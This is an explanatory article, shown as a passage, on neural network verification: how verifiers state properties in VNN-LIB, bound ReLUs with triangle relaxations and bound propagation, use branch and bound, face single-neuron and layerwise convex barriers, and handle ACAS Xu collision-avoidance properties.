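# Properties that neural network verifiers can state but rarely prove

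## How a verifier states a property and tries to prove it

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses mathematics to prove facts about programs. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of permitted inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries to prove the claim for every input in the set. Testing cannot prove such a claim when the set is infinite, because a network that passes a million tests may still fail on an untested input. Engineers want these proofs for networks that warn of aircraft collisions, steer machines or estimate when a part will wear out.

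Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at a competition called VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, whose main track had 3,373 problems.

Most of these networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant. A ReLU then computes max(0, v), which replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If a network had only linear layers, finding its smallest output over a box of inputs would take one line of algebra. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) note in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that ReLUs turn a problem solvable by linear programming (minimising a linear function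 under linear constraints) into an NP-hard one, for which every known method needs exponential time in the worst case.

### A query describes a counterexample

Bunel and colleagues work with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One hidden neuron computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), the other computes b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = −a − b. They aim to prove that y > −5 for all permitted inputs.

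At most one of a and b can be positive at a time, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂|. Its smallest value is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the claim is true. The margin is the distance between the true extreme value and the threshold, which is 1 here.

Verifiers read such problems in a text format called VNN-LIB. Leaving out the line that gives the version, the toy problem looks like this in version 2.0:

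```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0]  2.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1]  2.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] -5.0))
```

The first block declares a network with two inputs and one output. The next four assertions define the input box by setting a lower and an upper limit on each input. The last line asserts y ≤ −5, which is the opposite of the claim.

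A query consists of a network and constraints on its inputs and outputs, which together describe a counterexample to the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a query as satisfiable if some input meets all the constraints at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For example, if the property is that every input in a given box gives y > −5, the query describes an input in that box that gives y ≤ −5. The property holds exactly when no such input exists, so a verifier proves it by returning "unsatisfiable" and refutes it by returning "satisfiable".

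The reversal lets anyone check a refutation by running the network on the input said to violate the property. The competition uses this check when two tools disagree, and the tool that reports a violation must supply the input. A proof of unsatisfiability has no similarly short witness. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, the competition deters wrong answers by deducting 150 points for each one, while a correct answer earns 10.

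Negation also swaps "and" with "or". Local robustness, the most common property in the field, requires a classifier to keep its answer under all small changes to one image, so the score of the correct class must beat the score of class 1 and of class 2 and so on. The query has to describe a failure, which occurs if class 1 or class 2 or any other wrong class wins. Bunel and colleagues encode such combinations as extra layers at the end of the network, which leaves a single output that must stay above zero. For the toy network, the extra layer adds 5, and the smallest value of the new output is the margin, 1.

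Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, but many verifiers treat them as exact functions of real numbers. Anyone who writes "real" in a query, as in the example, permits this treatment and, as Roy and colleagues put it, accepts that the result may be unsound for the program that actually runs. Version 1.0 of the format had no way to specify this and allowed only one network per query, a limit that a later section discusses.

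### Enclosing one ReLU in a triangle

A verifier cannot try every input, so it replaces each ReLU with something simpler that encloses it. Suppose the value v entering a ReLU lies in the interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns v unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. In both cases it is linear over the interval and needs no approximation. It needs approximating only when l is negative and u is positive. Such a neuron is called unstable because its ReLU can be on or off within the input set.

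For an unstable neuron, two lower limits are obvious, max(0, v) ≥ 0 and max(0, v) ≥ v. The upper limit is the straight line through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is u/(u − l), so

max(0, v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so the line between its ends never dips below it. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph itself, and any convex region that contains the graph must contain them too, which is why this triangle relaxation is the tightest possible linear relaxation of one ReLU taken alone. (How much is lost by taking ReLUs one at a time is a matter for the next section.)

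The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at v = 0, where the ReLU equals 0 and the line equals −lu/(u − l). The triangle has a horizontal side of length |l| and a height of u, so its area is |l|u/2. On a symmetric interval [−r, r], the largest gap is r/2 and the area is r²/2.

The choice of enclosure matters a good deal. Reluplex, an influential verifier from 2017, bounded an unstable ReLU from above with the flat line at height u. On [−r, r], this encloses an area of 3r²/2, three times that of the triangle. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) also use the area between the upper and lower lines to judge relaxations of other functions, such as the sine.

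For a neuron in the first layer, l and u can be calculated directly from the input box. If the box extends a distance ε from its centre in every input, and v equals c at the centre, then l = c − r and u = c + r, where r is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Doubling ε therefore doubles r. Substituting these bounds into the formulas gives a gap of (r² − c²)/(2r) and an area of (r² − c²)/2 when r exceeds |c|, and no gap otherwise.

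A neuron with c = 3 is stable at r = 2 and has no gap. At r = 4 it is unstable, with a gap of 0.875. At r = 8 the box is only twice as wide, but the gap is nearly four times as large, at about 3.4. A larger input box therefore makes the verifier bound every unstable neuron more loosely, and it also makes some stable neurons unstable. Loose bounds on one layer then widen the intervals that enter the next, where the triangles grow and more neurons become unstable.

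Local robustness properties limit these difficulties by keeping the input box small. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark, for instance, lets each pixel value change by 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A global property covers the network's whole operating range, so its box can't be kept small.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

The crudest way to use such enclosures is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. In the toy network, x₁ + x₂ lies in [−4, 4], and so does −x₁ − x₂. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 4, and y = −a − b cannot fall below −8. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the claim, which needs a lower bound of −5. It is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that a and b depend on the same sum, and so allows both to equal 4 at once, which is impossible.

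Bound propagation keeps that dependence by carrying linear expressions instead of numbers. It starts at the output and works backwards. Whenever it meets a ReLU, it replaces it by one of its bounding lines: for a lower limit on the output it takes the lower line if the ReLU enters with a positive coefficient and the upper line if the coefficient is negative. In the toy network both coefficients are −1. Writing s for x₁ + x₂, the upper lines are (s + 4)/2 for a and (−s + 4)/2 for b, hence

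y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (−s + 4)/2 = −4.

The sum s cancels, and the limit of −4 holds on the whole box. It exceeds −5, so the property is proved without any search. It also equals the true minimum, so the relaxation gap, the distance between the computed limit and the true extreme value, is zero. (Bunel and colleagues print a refined lower limit of −3 for this example, but their own equations rule that out: the input (2, 2) gives −4.)

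In general the inputs do not cancel, and the procedure ends with an expression of the form A·x + c. Its minimum over a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε is A·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. Each bounding line requires l and u for its neuron, so the method first runs the same calculation with that neuron as the output, starting with neurons in the earliest layer. Researchers call l and u intermediate bounds.

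CROWN is the best-known method of this type, and DeepPoly works similarly. The developers of the verifier nnenum mention both as models for bounding each neuron with a single lower and a single upper line (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Having a single lower line means giving up one side of the triangle. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes its replacement, the line αv, with a slope α anywhere between 0 and 1. Every such line stays below the ReLU, since αv ≤ v when v is positive and αv ≤ 0 when v is negative.

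The best slope depends on the rest of the network. On a symmetric interval, the area between αv and the upper line is r² for every α, so minimizing the area can't determine the slope. If the toy output is instead y = a + b, its true minimum is 0, and the lower lines give y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)s. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a limit of −4, while any two equal slopes give exactly 0. α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for slopes that raise the limit. It can stop at any step because every setting it tries gives a valid limit.

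A linear programming solver could use both lower sides of the triangle at once and often get a tighter limit. Verifiers mostly avoid this because of the computation it takes. Wang and colleagues report that CROWN is a few orders of magnitude faster, largely because it runs well on graphics processors and linear programming solvers do not.

All these methods are incomplete. A method proves the property if the computed limit clears the threshold, but otherwise it can't determine whether the property holds, because the network may violate it or the relaxation may be too loose.

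### Branch and bound

When the first limit does not prove the property, a verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces and compute a limit for each one. This method, called branch and bound, keeps a list of undecided pieces. It takes one from the list, splits it, computes new limits for the parts, discards each part whose limit clears the threshold and puts the others back. If the list becomes empty, no counterexample can exist and the property is proved. If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports that input. Otherwise it continues until time runs out.

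Input splitting cuts the input box into smaller boxes. On the toy network, interval arithmetic alone gives a lower bound of −8. Halving both sides of the input box produces four smaller boxes. In two of them, x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, so one ReLU is off and the other outputs at most 4. In the other two, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2. Interval arithmetic therefore gives y ≥ −4 on all four boxes, which proves the claim.

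Neuron splitting divides the cases by the state of an unstable neuron and leaves the input box unchanged. Splitting on a gives one case with s ≥ 0 and one with s < 0. When s ≥ 0, the input to b is −s, which cannot be positive, so b = 0 and y ≥ −4. By symmetry, the same bound holds when s < 0.

However, a method that computes the range of −s from the box alone still gets [−4, 4] and still returns −8, because the box does not include the condition s ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation has this problem, and Wang and colleagues built β-CROWN to fix it. They attach a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split condition, add the product to the linear expression, and tune the multipliers by gradient as well. On a common image benchmark, β-CROWN ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver.

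Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends mostly on the number of inputs. Splitting the input box tightens the limits in every layer, whereas splitting a neuron deep in the network may do little for the layers before it. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every side once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and would give 2 to the power 3,072 boxes, far too many to check. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs and inadequate on large convolutional networks, for which they developed a rule for choosing which neuron to split. Verifiers still choose between the two methods in this way. The team behind PyRAT, a French tool, told Kaulen and colleagues that the tool splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ones.

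A complete verifier decides every query of its class if it has enough time. For ReLU networks, neuron splitting provides this guarantee. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, so linear programming can settle that case exactly. But k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, and thirty neurons are enough for more than a billion. Splitting never makes functions such as the sine linear, because they stay curved on every interval. The verifier has to choose where to cut them, and that choice can determine whether the proof succeeds. On one network of sine neurons, Shi and colleagues raised the share of properties proved from 4% to 60% with a branch-and-bound method designed for such functions.

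A complete verifier still has loose bounds, and they make it run longer. It can discard a box only when the relaxation gap there is smaller than the margin, and otherwise it must keep splitting. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the box's width, a property with half the margin needs boxes half as wide wherever the output comes close to the threshold. With five inputs, that means 32 times as many boxes in those places.

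Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, attribute much of the computation to the intermediate bounds. Recomputing them for every piece takes so long that existing verifiers usually calculate them once, for the whole input set, and reuse them. In one example, a network with three hidden layers, a full recalculation took 10 seconds per piece. Their faster method of tightening the bounds took 0.3 seconds, and in some cases the tighter bounds removed 96% of the pieces.

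The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples by following gradients, then tried CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to the same kind of bounds, proved 1,982. The two were much closer in refutations, with 1,007 and 1,182, which suggests that splitting helps mainly with proofs.

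The comparison is slightly unfair to SuperSimple. The report counts it in only 17 benchmarks, against 24 for the winner, and several image benchmarks left out the cases that plain CROWN can prove. Still, the direction of the result is hard to doubt.

### What stands between a true property and its proof

A complete verifier is of no use if it needs a century to decide a query. The competition's time limits, which suggest how long users might wait, are 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier and 100 seconds for some image classifiers. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 local robustness queries undecided in runs by Konstantin Kaulen that Ladner and colleagues report.

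Practical expressiveness is the set of properties that a verifier can prove or disprove within a realistic time limit. It is smaller than the set of properties that the verifier's format can state. It depends on the verifier, the machine and the time limit, and it can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

Competition scores are a poor measure of how often verifiers can prove the properties they can state. In 2026 α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but people who propose benchmarks tend to choose problems within reach, and nobody counts the properties that never became benchmarks. The vision-transformer benchmark uses models with fewer layers and attention heads because full models are too difficult to verify. A benchmark on database software uses a single larger network instead of a tree of small ones because verifiers could not handle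 the switch between them.

A property may lack a proof because the query format cannot express it, so no verifier ever receives the query. Another possible reason is that the verifier's bounds are too loose to complete a proof within the time limit, even though a better relaxation or a better choice of splits would do so. The problem may also be hard for every method. NP-hardness implies that such queries exist unless P = NP, but it does not show whether a given query is one of them. Finally, the property may be false. A counterexample would settle that, but counterexamples can be hard to find, and the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of queries with planted counterexamples that gradient search tends to miss.

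A verifier can time out because its bounds are loose, because the problem is hard, or because it hasn't found an existing counterexample, and the timeout alone doesn't show which. If a second verifier proves the property, the problem was evidently not hard for every method, and the first verifier failed because of its bounds or splitting rules. If every verifier fails, the cause remains unclear, and someone has to examine the query: how large its input box is, how many neurons are unstable, how small the margin is, and whether the same property becomes provable when the network or the formulation changes. Which of the four reasons accounts for most of the missing proofs is an open question, and the competition's scores can't be used to settle it because a timeout earns zero points whatever caused it.

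## The maximum of two numbers

A network with a single ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

f(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y).

If x is larger than y, the ReLU returns x − y, so f(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y equals x. Otherwise the ReLU returns 0 and f equals y. When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the largest value of f is 1. We can find this without a verifier by evaluating f once at the upper right corner of the box, because f never falls when x or y rises. A failed proof here must therefore come from the verifier's bounds, not from the hardness of the problem or the query format.

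### One pass and three splits

Suppose the claim is that f never exceeds 1.2, which is true with a margin of 0.2. The ReLU receives v = x − y, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the neuron is unstable and the upper side of its triangle is the line (v + 1)/2. Hence

f(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

The right-hand side reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). That is above 1.2, so one pass does not prove the claim.

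The error of 0.5 arises at the corner, where x − y is 0 and the ReLU returns 0, but the triangle allows any output up to ½. The ReLU is off along the whole top edge of the square, because x − y can't be positive when y = 1. The triangle doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the interval [−1, 1] and not on y. Tuning slopes as α-CROWN does wouldn't help, since it changes only the lower line.

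Input splitting does help. On a box of width a and height b where the neuron is unstable, the same substitution gives the limit

Y + ua/(a + b),

where Y is the largest y in the box and u is the largest value of x − y. Cutting the square at x = ½ leaves a left half with a limit of 7/6, which passes, and a right half with a limit of 4/3, which doesn't. Cutting the right half at y = ½ separates a lower square, where x is never below y and the limit is exactly 1, from an upper square with a limit of 5/4. That is still too high, so the verifier cuts the upper square at x = ¾. Now all four boxes pass:

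| Range of x | Range of y | Upper limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 | 7/6 |
| ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | 1 |
| ½ to ¾ | ½ to 1 | 13/12 |
| ¾ to 1 | ½ to 1 | 7/6 |

The worst limit is 7/6, or about 1.17, and the claim holds after three splits.

### A true claim that input splitting never proves

The claim that f never exceeds 1 is also true, but its margin is 0. However the verifier cuts the square, one box contains the corner (1, 1). If that box has sides a and b, then x − y ranges from −a to b on it, and the limit is

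1 + ab/(a + b).

This is greater than 1 for all positive a and b. Further axis-aligned input splits shrink the excess but never remove it, so no finite number of them proves the claim.

Splitting one neuron is enough to prove that f is at most 1. When the ReLU is on, f = y + (x − y) = x, and when it is off, f = y. Ordinary bound propagation proves the bound in both cases, even though it ignores the split condition, because x and y never exceed 1 on the square.

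For margins between 0.2 and 0, the number of boxes grows slowly as the margin shrinks. A square of side s in the corner has a limit of 1 + s/2. Three cuts divide it into quarters. The upper left and lower right quarters pass because the neuron is stable there, and the lower left quarter passes because its limit is 1 − s/4. Only the upper right quarter has a limit above 1, which is 1 + s/4, so each round of three cuts halves the excess. A margin of 0.001 takes nine rounds and leaves 28 boxes, and halving the margin again takes three more cuts.

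This is cheap because only one corner causes trouble. Compare the function

g(x, y) = max(0, x − y) − max(0, x − y),

which is a clumsy way of writing zero. A verifier that relaxes its two ReLUs separately can't cancel them, and computes an upper limit of s/2 on every square of side s along the diagonal x = y. Proving that g stays below 0.001 by the same quartering takes 512 small squares on the diagonal and 1,534 boxes in all. Halving the margin roughly doubles that number.

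The number of boxes needed depends on both the margin and the size of the region where the margin is small. For f, that region is a point, and for g, the relevant part is a line. With five inputs, the region could have four dimensions, and halving the margin would then multiply the number of boxes along it by 16.

### Other networks for the same function

Using a different formula for f does not fix the problem. ReLU networks can compute a maximum in infinitely many ways. One is half of x + y + |x − y|, with two ReLUs for the absolute value, and it also gets a limit of 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network for the maximum avoids the problem.

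In the theorem, the analysis of a network is precise if, on every box of inputs, the computed bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of the network's output. A relaxation can express a function precisely if at least one network computes that function and has a precise analysis under that relaxation.

The requirement has to cover every box because anyone who knows the answer for a single box can build it into the network. The network 1 − max(0, 1 − f(x, y)) agrees with f on the unit square, and even interval arithmetic gives its exact limits there, 0 and 1. On the smaller square where x and y go up to ½, the extra ReLU has no effect, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 0.75 instead of the true 0.5.

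The proof looks at a small piece of the diagonal. A finite network has finitely many creases, the places where one of its ReLUs switches. So somewhere on the line x = y there is a point with a neighbourhood that no crease crosses, apart from creases that run along the line itself. Within that neighbourhood, Baader and colleagues reduce a network of any depth to the form

b + w₁x + w₂y + α·max(0, x − y),

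without loosening the triangle's limits. Matching this form to the maximum forces b = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and α = 1, which is f again. Shifting and rescaling turns the neighbourhood into the unit square, where the limit is 1.5 instead of 1. Every network that computes the maximum therefore has some box, perhaps a tiny one, on which the triangle relaxation overestimates it.

The theorem also covers every other single-neuron relaxation, since none is tighter than the triangle. Baader and colleagues also asked which functions of one input each relaxation can express precisely. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute, and two restricted classes of them. In the table, "yes" means that every function in the class has at least one network with a precise analysis, and "open" means that they left the question unanswered.

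| Inputs | Relaxation | All piecewise linear | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Interval arithmetic | no | yes | no | yes |
| One | DeepPoly, lower line always 0 | open | yes | yes | yes |
| One | DeepPoly, lower line always v | open | yes | yes | yes |
| One | Triangle | open | yes | yes | yes |
| One | All ReLUs of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
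| Two or more | Triangle | no | no | no | no |

With one input, interval arithmetic fails even on |x|, while DeepPoly and the triangle can handle every convex function. The triangle also allows more ways to build the network. A convex function made of n straight pieces can be written as a linear term plus n − 1 ReLUs, one at each bend. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives 2^(n − 1) networks, and the triangle is precise for all of them. With its lower line fixed at 0, DeepPoly is precise for exactly one network of a similar form.

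With two inputs, these verifiers cannot exactly analyze even some functions that are both convex and monotone, such as the maximum. Baader and colleagues find this surprising, because a monotone function is trivial to analyze exactly on a box.

The theorem proved a limitation that researchers had already observed. In 2019 Salman and colleagues put many incomplete methods, including interval arithmetic and DeepPoly, into a common framework and showed that none of them can be more precise than the triangle. According to Baader and colleagues' summary of that work, a substantial gap remained on a wide range of networks between the robustness that the triangle could prove and the upper limit on robustness. Researchers call this the single-neuron convex barrier.

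The theorem rules out limits that are exact on every box, but proving a property requires only a limit that clears the threshold. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the error. A related theorem, discussed in a later section, shows that for any continuous function, some network that approximates it allows almost exact limits.

### Relaxing neurons jointly

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states that the triangle is the strongest convex description of a ReLU given only the interval of its input. In the example, a verifier can use the whole square, on which max(0, x − y) is never greater than 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives f ≤ 1, the exact limit, without a split.

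The inequality max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y relates the ReLU's output to a quantity other than its own input. Relaxations that use such inequalities are called multi-neuron relaxations. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses the maximum to show that the choice of variables in these relaxations matters. An early method, k-ReLU, groups up to k unstable neurons with their own inputs. The network for f has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and returns 1.5 for every k. A relaxation that relates this ReLU to everything entering its layer returns exactly 1. For g, relaxing the two identical ReLUs together makes them cancel.

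Baader and colleagues also showed that a joint relaxation with enough resources is exact for every network with a single hidden layer. A second hidden layer can break this. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, whose first layer computes

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network uses four ReLUs to compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

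The points (u₁, u₂) that some input can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On the triangle the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which has a minimum of 1. On the segments one coordinate is 0, so the output is again at least 1, and the true minimum is therefore 1.

The input (−1, −1) produces the point (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. No input produces that midpoint, but a relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't exclude it, because the constraints for later layers have to allow every point in the relaxed first layer. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, so this method can't prove that the output stays above 0.5, even with the tightest possible relaxation of each layer.

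Mao and colleagues prove that for every convex polytope of inputs (a region with flat sides, such as a box) and every number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the lower bound from the tightest layerwise relaxation. A large error isn't alarming by itself, because multiplying the last layer by 1,000 multiplies both the error and the margin by 1,000. They also prove that the relaxation can allow a range of outputs any number of times wider than the true range, which is more informative because rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

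Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the barrier either. Suppose a method handles 90% of a network's layers at once. Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of the example with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, adding them until no group of layers that the method handles together spans both halves. The network still computes the same function, but the error returns. This works for every fraction below 100%. At 100%, the method has to find the tightest convex description of the entire network, which amounts to solving the original problem. They call the result a universal convex barrier and extend it to networks with sigmoid or tanh in place of ReLU.

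These theorems show that for every convex relaxation, there is a network on which it fails, but they don't establish how large the error is on networks that people train.

### Two remedies

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to make a layerwise joint relaxation exact. One is to add neurons. If a network's output z has a true minimum m and a true maximum n on the input set, then

m + max(0, z − m) − max(0, z − n)

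equals z for every permitted input. The two ReLU outputs differ by at least 0 and at most n − m, and a joint relaxation retains this fact, so it computes the limits m and n however loose its bounds on z were. Of course, whoever adds these neurons must already know m and n, and Mao and colleagues say that the construction isn't practical.

They present it as something that no single-neuron relaxation can achieve, and cite the theorem on the maximum. The comparison is uneven. Their construction is exact on one given input set, whereas the theorem of Baader and colleagues concerns every box. On one given set, nesting the two ReLUs instead of subtracting them, as in

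n − max(0, n − m − max(0, z − m)),

gives exact limits even with interval arithmetic. The maximum itself is better evidence for joint relaxation, which bounds f exactly on every box without any added neurons.

The other remedy is to partition the input set. If a piece is a convex polytope and its image after each layer is also a convex polytope, the layerwise joint relaxation is exact on that piece. In the example with the two spikes, splitting by the signs of the two first-layer neurons separates the triangle from each spike. Each case then contains only reachable points of the first layer, and the limit rises to the true minimum of 1.

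To compare how many pieces single-neuron and layerwise relaxations need, Mao and colleagues define a branch and bound procedure that splits unstable neurons and closes a piece only when its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. With a single-neuron relaxation, this requires all the piece's neurons to be stable. With the tightest layerwise relaxation, it requires only that the piece's image after every layer be a convex polytope, which may happen earlier. The partition complexity is the number of closed pieces at the end, under the least favourable order of splits.

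The paper proves that the joint relaxation's partition complexity is never higher than the single-neuron relaxation's. The two are equal for any network without unstable neurons, although the paper's discussion calls the joint relaxation's "strictly lower". For a network that computes the maximum of d numbers by comparing them one after another, the joint relaxation needs one piece and the single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1), which is 524,288 for 20 numbers.

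A verifier can prove a property without checking every combination of ReLU states, because it can choose the order of its splits and discard a piece once its upper limit is within the threshold. Let M be the maximum of the first 19 numbers, so that the output is x₂₀ + max(0, M − x₂₀). Splitting the last ReLU first gives one case in which the output is x₂₀, which is at most 1 whatever the states of the other 18 neurons. In the other case the output is M, and the verifier can split the last remaining ReLU in the same way. After 19 splits it has 20 pieces and has proved that the maximum is at most 1.

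Partition complexity therefore poorly predicts how long a proof takes under a sensible branching rule. It also doesn't measure the computation each piece requires. Mao and colleagues note that the tightest layerwise relaxation already takes a lot of computation for large networks, and they leave a practical partitioning algorithm to future work.

### Measured gains in 2026

Experiments suggest that joint relaxation is worthwhile when a verifier applies it to only a few neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) added it to Marabou, a successor to the verifier Reluplex. Their method picks two or three neurons from one layer, using the kind of rule that verifiers normally use to choose which neuron to split, and computes joint bounds for those alone. Using so few neurons limits the computation, since two neurons need 4 combinations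 of bounds, three need 20 and four would need 72.

Marabou had almost four hours for each of 344 local robustness queries on classifiers of handwritten digits. It solved 202 with DeepPoly bounds and 301 with the partial method. When it computed joint bounds for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time.

The gains varied between networks. On one with eight layers of 100 neurons, the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries and DeepPoly solved 33. On a network that combined ReLUs with sign and maximum functions, each solved 18 of 36. On one with multiplications and a softmax layer, relaxing nearly all neurons worked best, solving all 36 queries, while the partial method solved 29. Shmuel and Katz compared different settings of Marabou, so these figures don't show what the method would add to a faster verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

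Mao and colleagues also used joint bounds only once, before the first split, then returned to DeepPoly because repeating the computation for every piece would have taken too long. They report that an earlier verifier, built by Ferrari and colleagues in 2022, also did best with joint relaxation before branching. Using joint relaxation only at the start limits how much of the theoretical reduction in the number of pieces a verifier can achieve, since that reduction assumes a joint relaxation of every piece.

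Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the dependence between neurons in a different way. In the maximum example, the pairs (x − y, y) fill a parallelogram. Ordinary bound propagation encloses it in a box, which discards the dependence that would have given f ≤ 1. Their method keeps the tilted shape that the linear layer produces, and replaces the computationally demanding constraint this requires with a sufficient condition that needs less computation and runs on graphics processors.

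They tested the new method on properties that limit the Euclidean length of the change to an image. Boxes approximate these limits particularly badly because the corner of a box around a 100-dimensional ball is ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. On five networks trained without any special smoothness constraint, the share of images classified correctly and proved robust was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method, and 27 to 63.5 points higher when the new method used branch and bound. On one of these networks, the share was 2.5% with β-CROWN and 96.5% with the new method and branch and bound, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 98.5%. Each image had a time limit of 150 seconds. The experiments covered only limits on Euclidean length, so the gains may not carry over to input boxes, the usual input sets in verification.

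Exact methods are also an alternative to joint relaxation. Solvers usually give each unstable neuron a yes-or-no variable for its on and off states. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) rewrite max(0, v) as (v + |v|)/2 and show that about half of these variables are unnecessary in the last layer of ReLUs. They get tighter bounds throughout the network by treating each earlier layer as if it were the last. An incomplete version of their verifier solved more queries than PRIMA, a multi-neuron method from 2022, in 44.6% less time. Under their rule, the lower limit for the maximum of two numbers needs no yes-or-no variable and the upper limit needs one, which corresponds to the single neuron split that proved f ≤ 1.

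## Aircraft collision avoidance: large regions with few inputs

Larger input boxes make bounds looser, but whether this makes claims about large regions hard to prove depends on how many inputs the region has. One of the oldest benchmarks in the field shows this. It uses the neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

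### What the properties cover

Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks in 2017, together with the verifier Reluplex. Three of them show how much the regions differ:

- Property 1: if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
- Property 3: if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
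- Property 7: a network for aircraft with a large vertical separation never advises a strong turn.

| Input | Operating range | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 55,948 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | all |
| Direction of the intruder (radians) | −π to π | all | −0.06 to 0.06 | all |
| Relative heading of the intruder (radians) | −π to π | all | 3.10 to π | all |
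| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | all |
| Speed of the intruder (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 | all |
| Share of the range by volume | | 0.02% | 0.0000025% | 100% |

Property 7 is the only one of the ten that covers the whole input range, and it is false. None of the properties that hold covers more than about 0.05% of that range. ACAS Xu is therefore weaker evidence about global properties than its reputation suggests. The proposal for a newer benchmark in the 2025 competition lists ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that cover only part of the state space.

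Volume makes these regions look smaller than they are, though. A box that spans 18% of the range of each of five inputs has the same volume as the box of property 1. A local robustness property that lets each pixel change by 1/255 in either direction spans 0.8% of the range of each input, so the sides of the ACAS Xu box are, on average, about 23 times as wide. (None of the ten properties requires similar situations to receive similar advice, which is a matter of global robustness and comes up in a later section.)

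### From days to seconds

Reluplex assigns a value to every neuron and then repairs the assignment. It first uses the simplex algorithm, the standard method of linear programming, to satisfy the linear constraints. Then it corrects a ReLU whose output does not match its input, which may break a linear constraint again. If the same ReLU needs too many corrections, Reluplex splits it into its on and off cases. In the worst case, splitting 300 neurons gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

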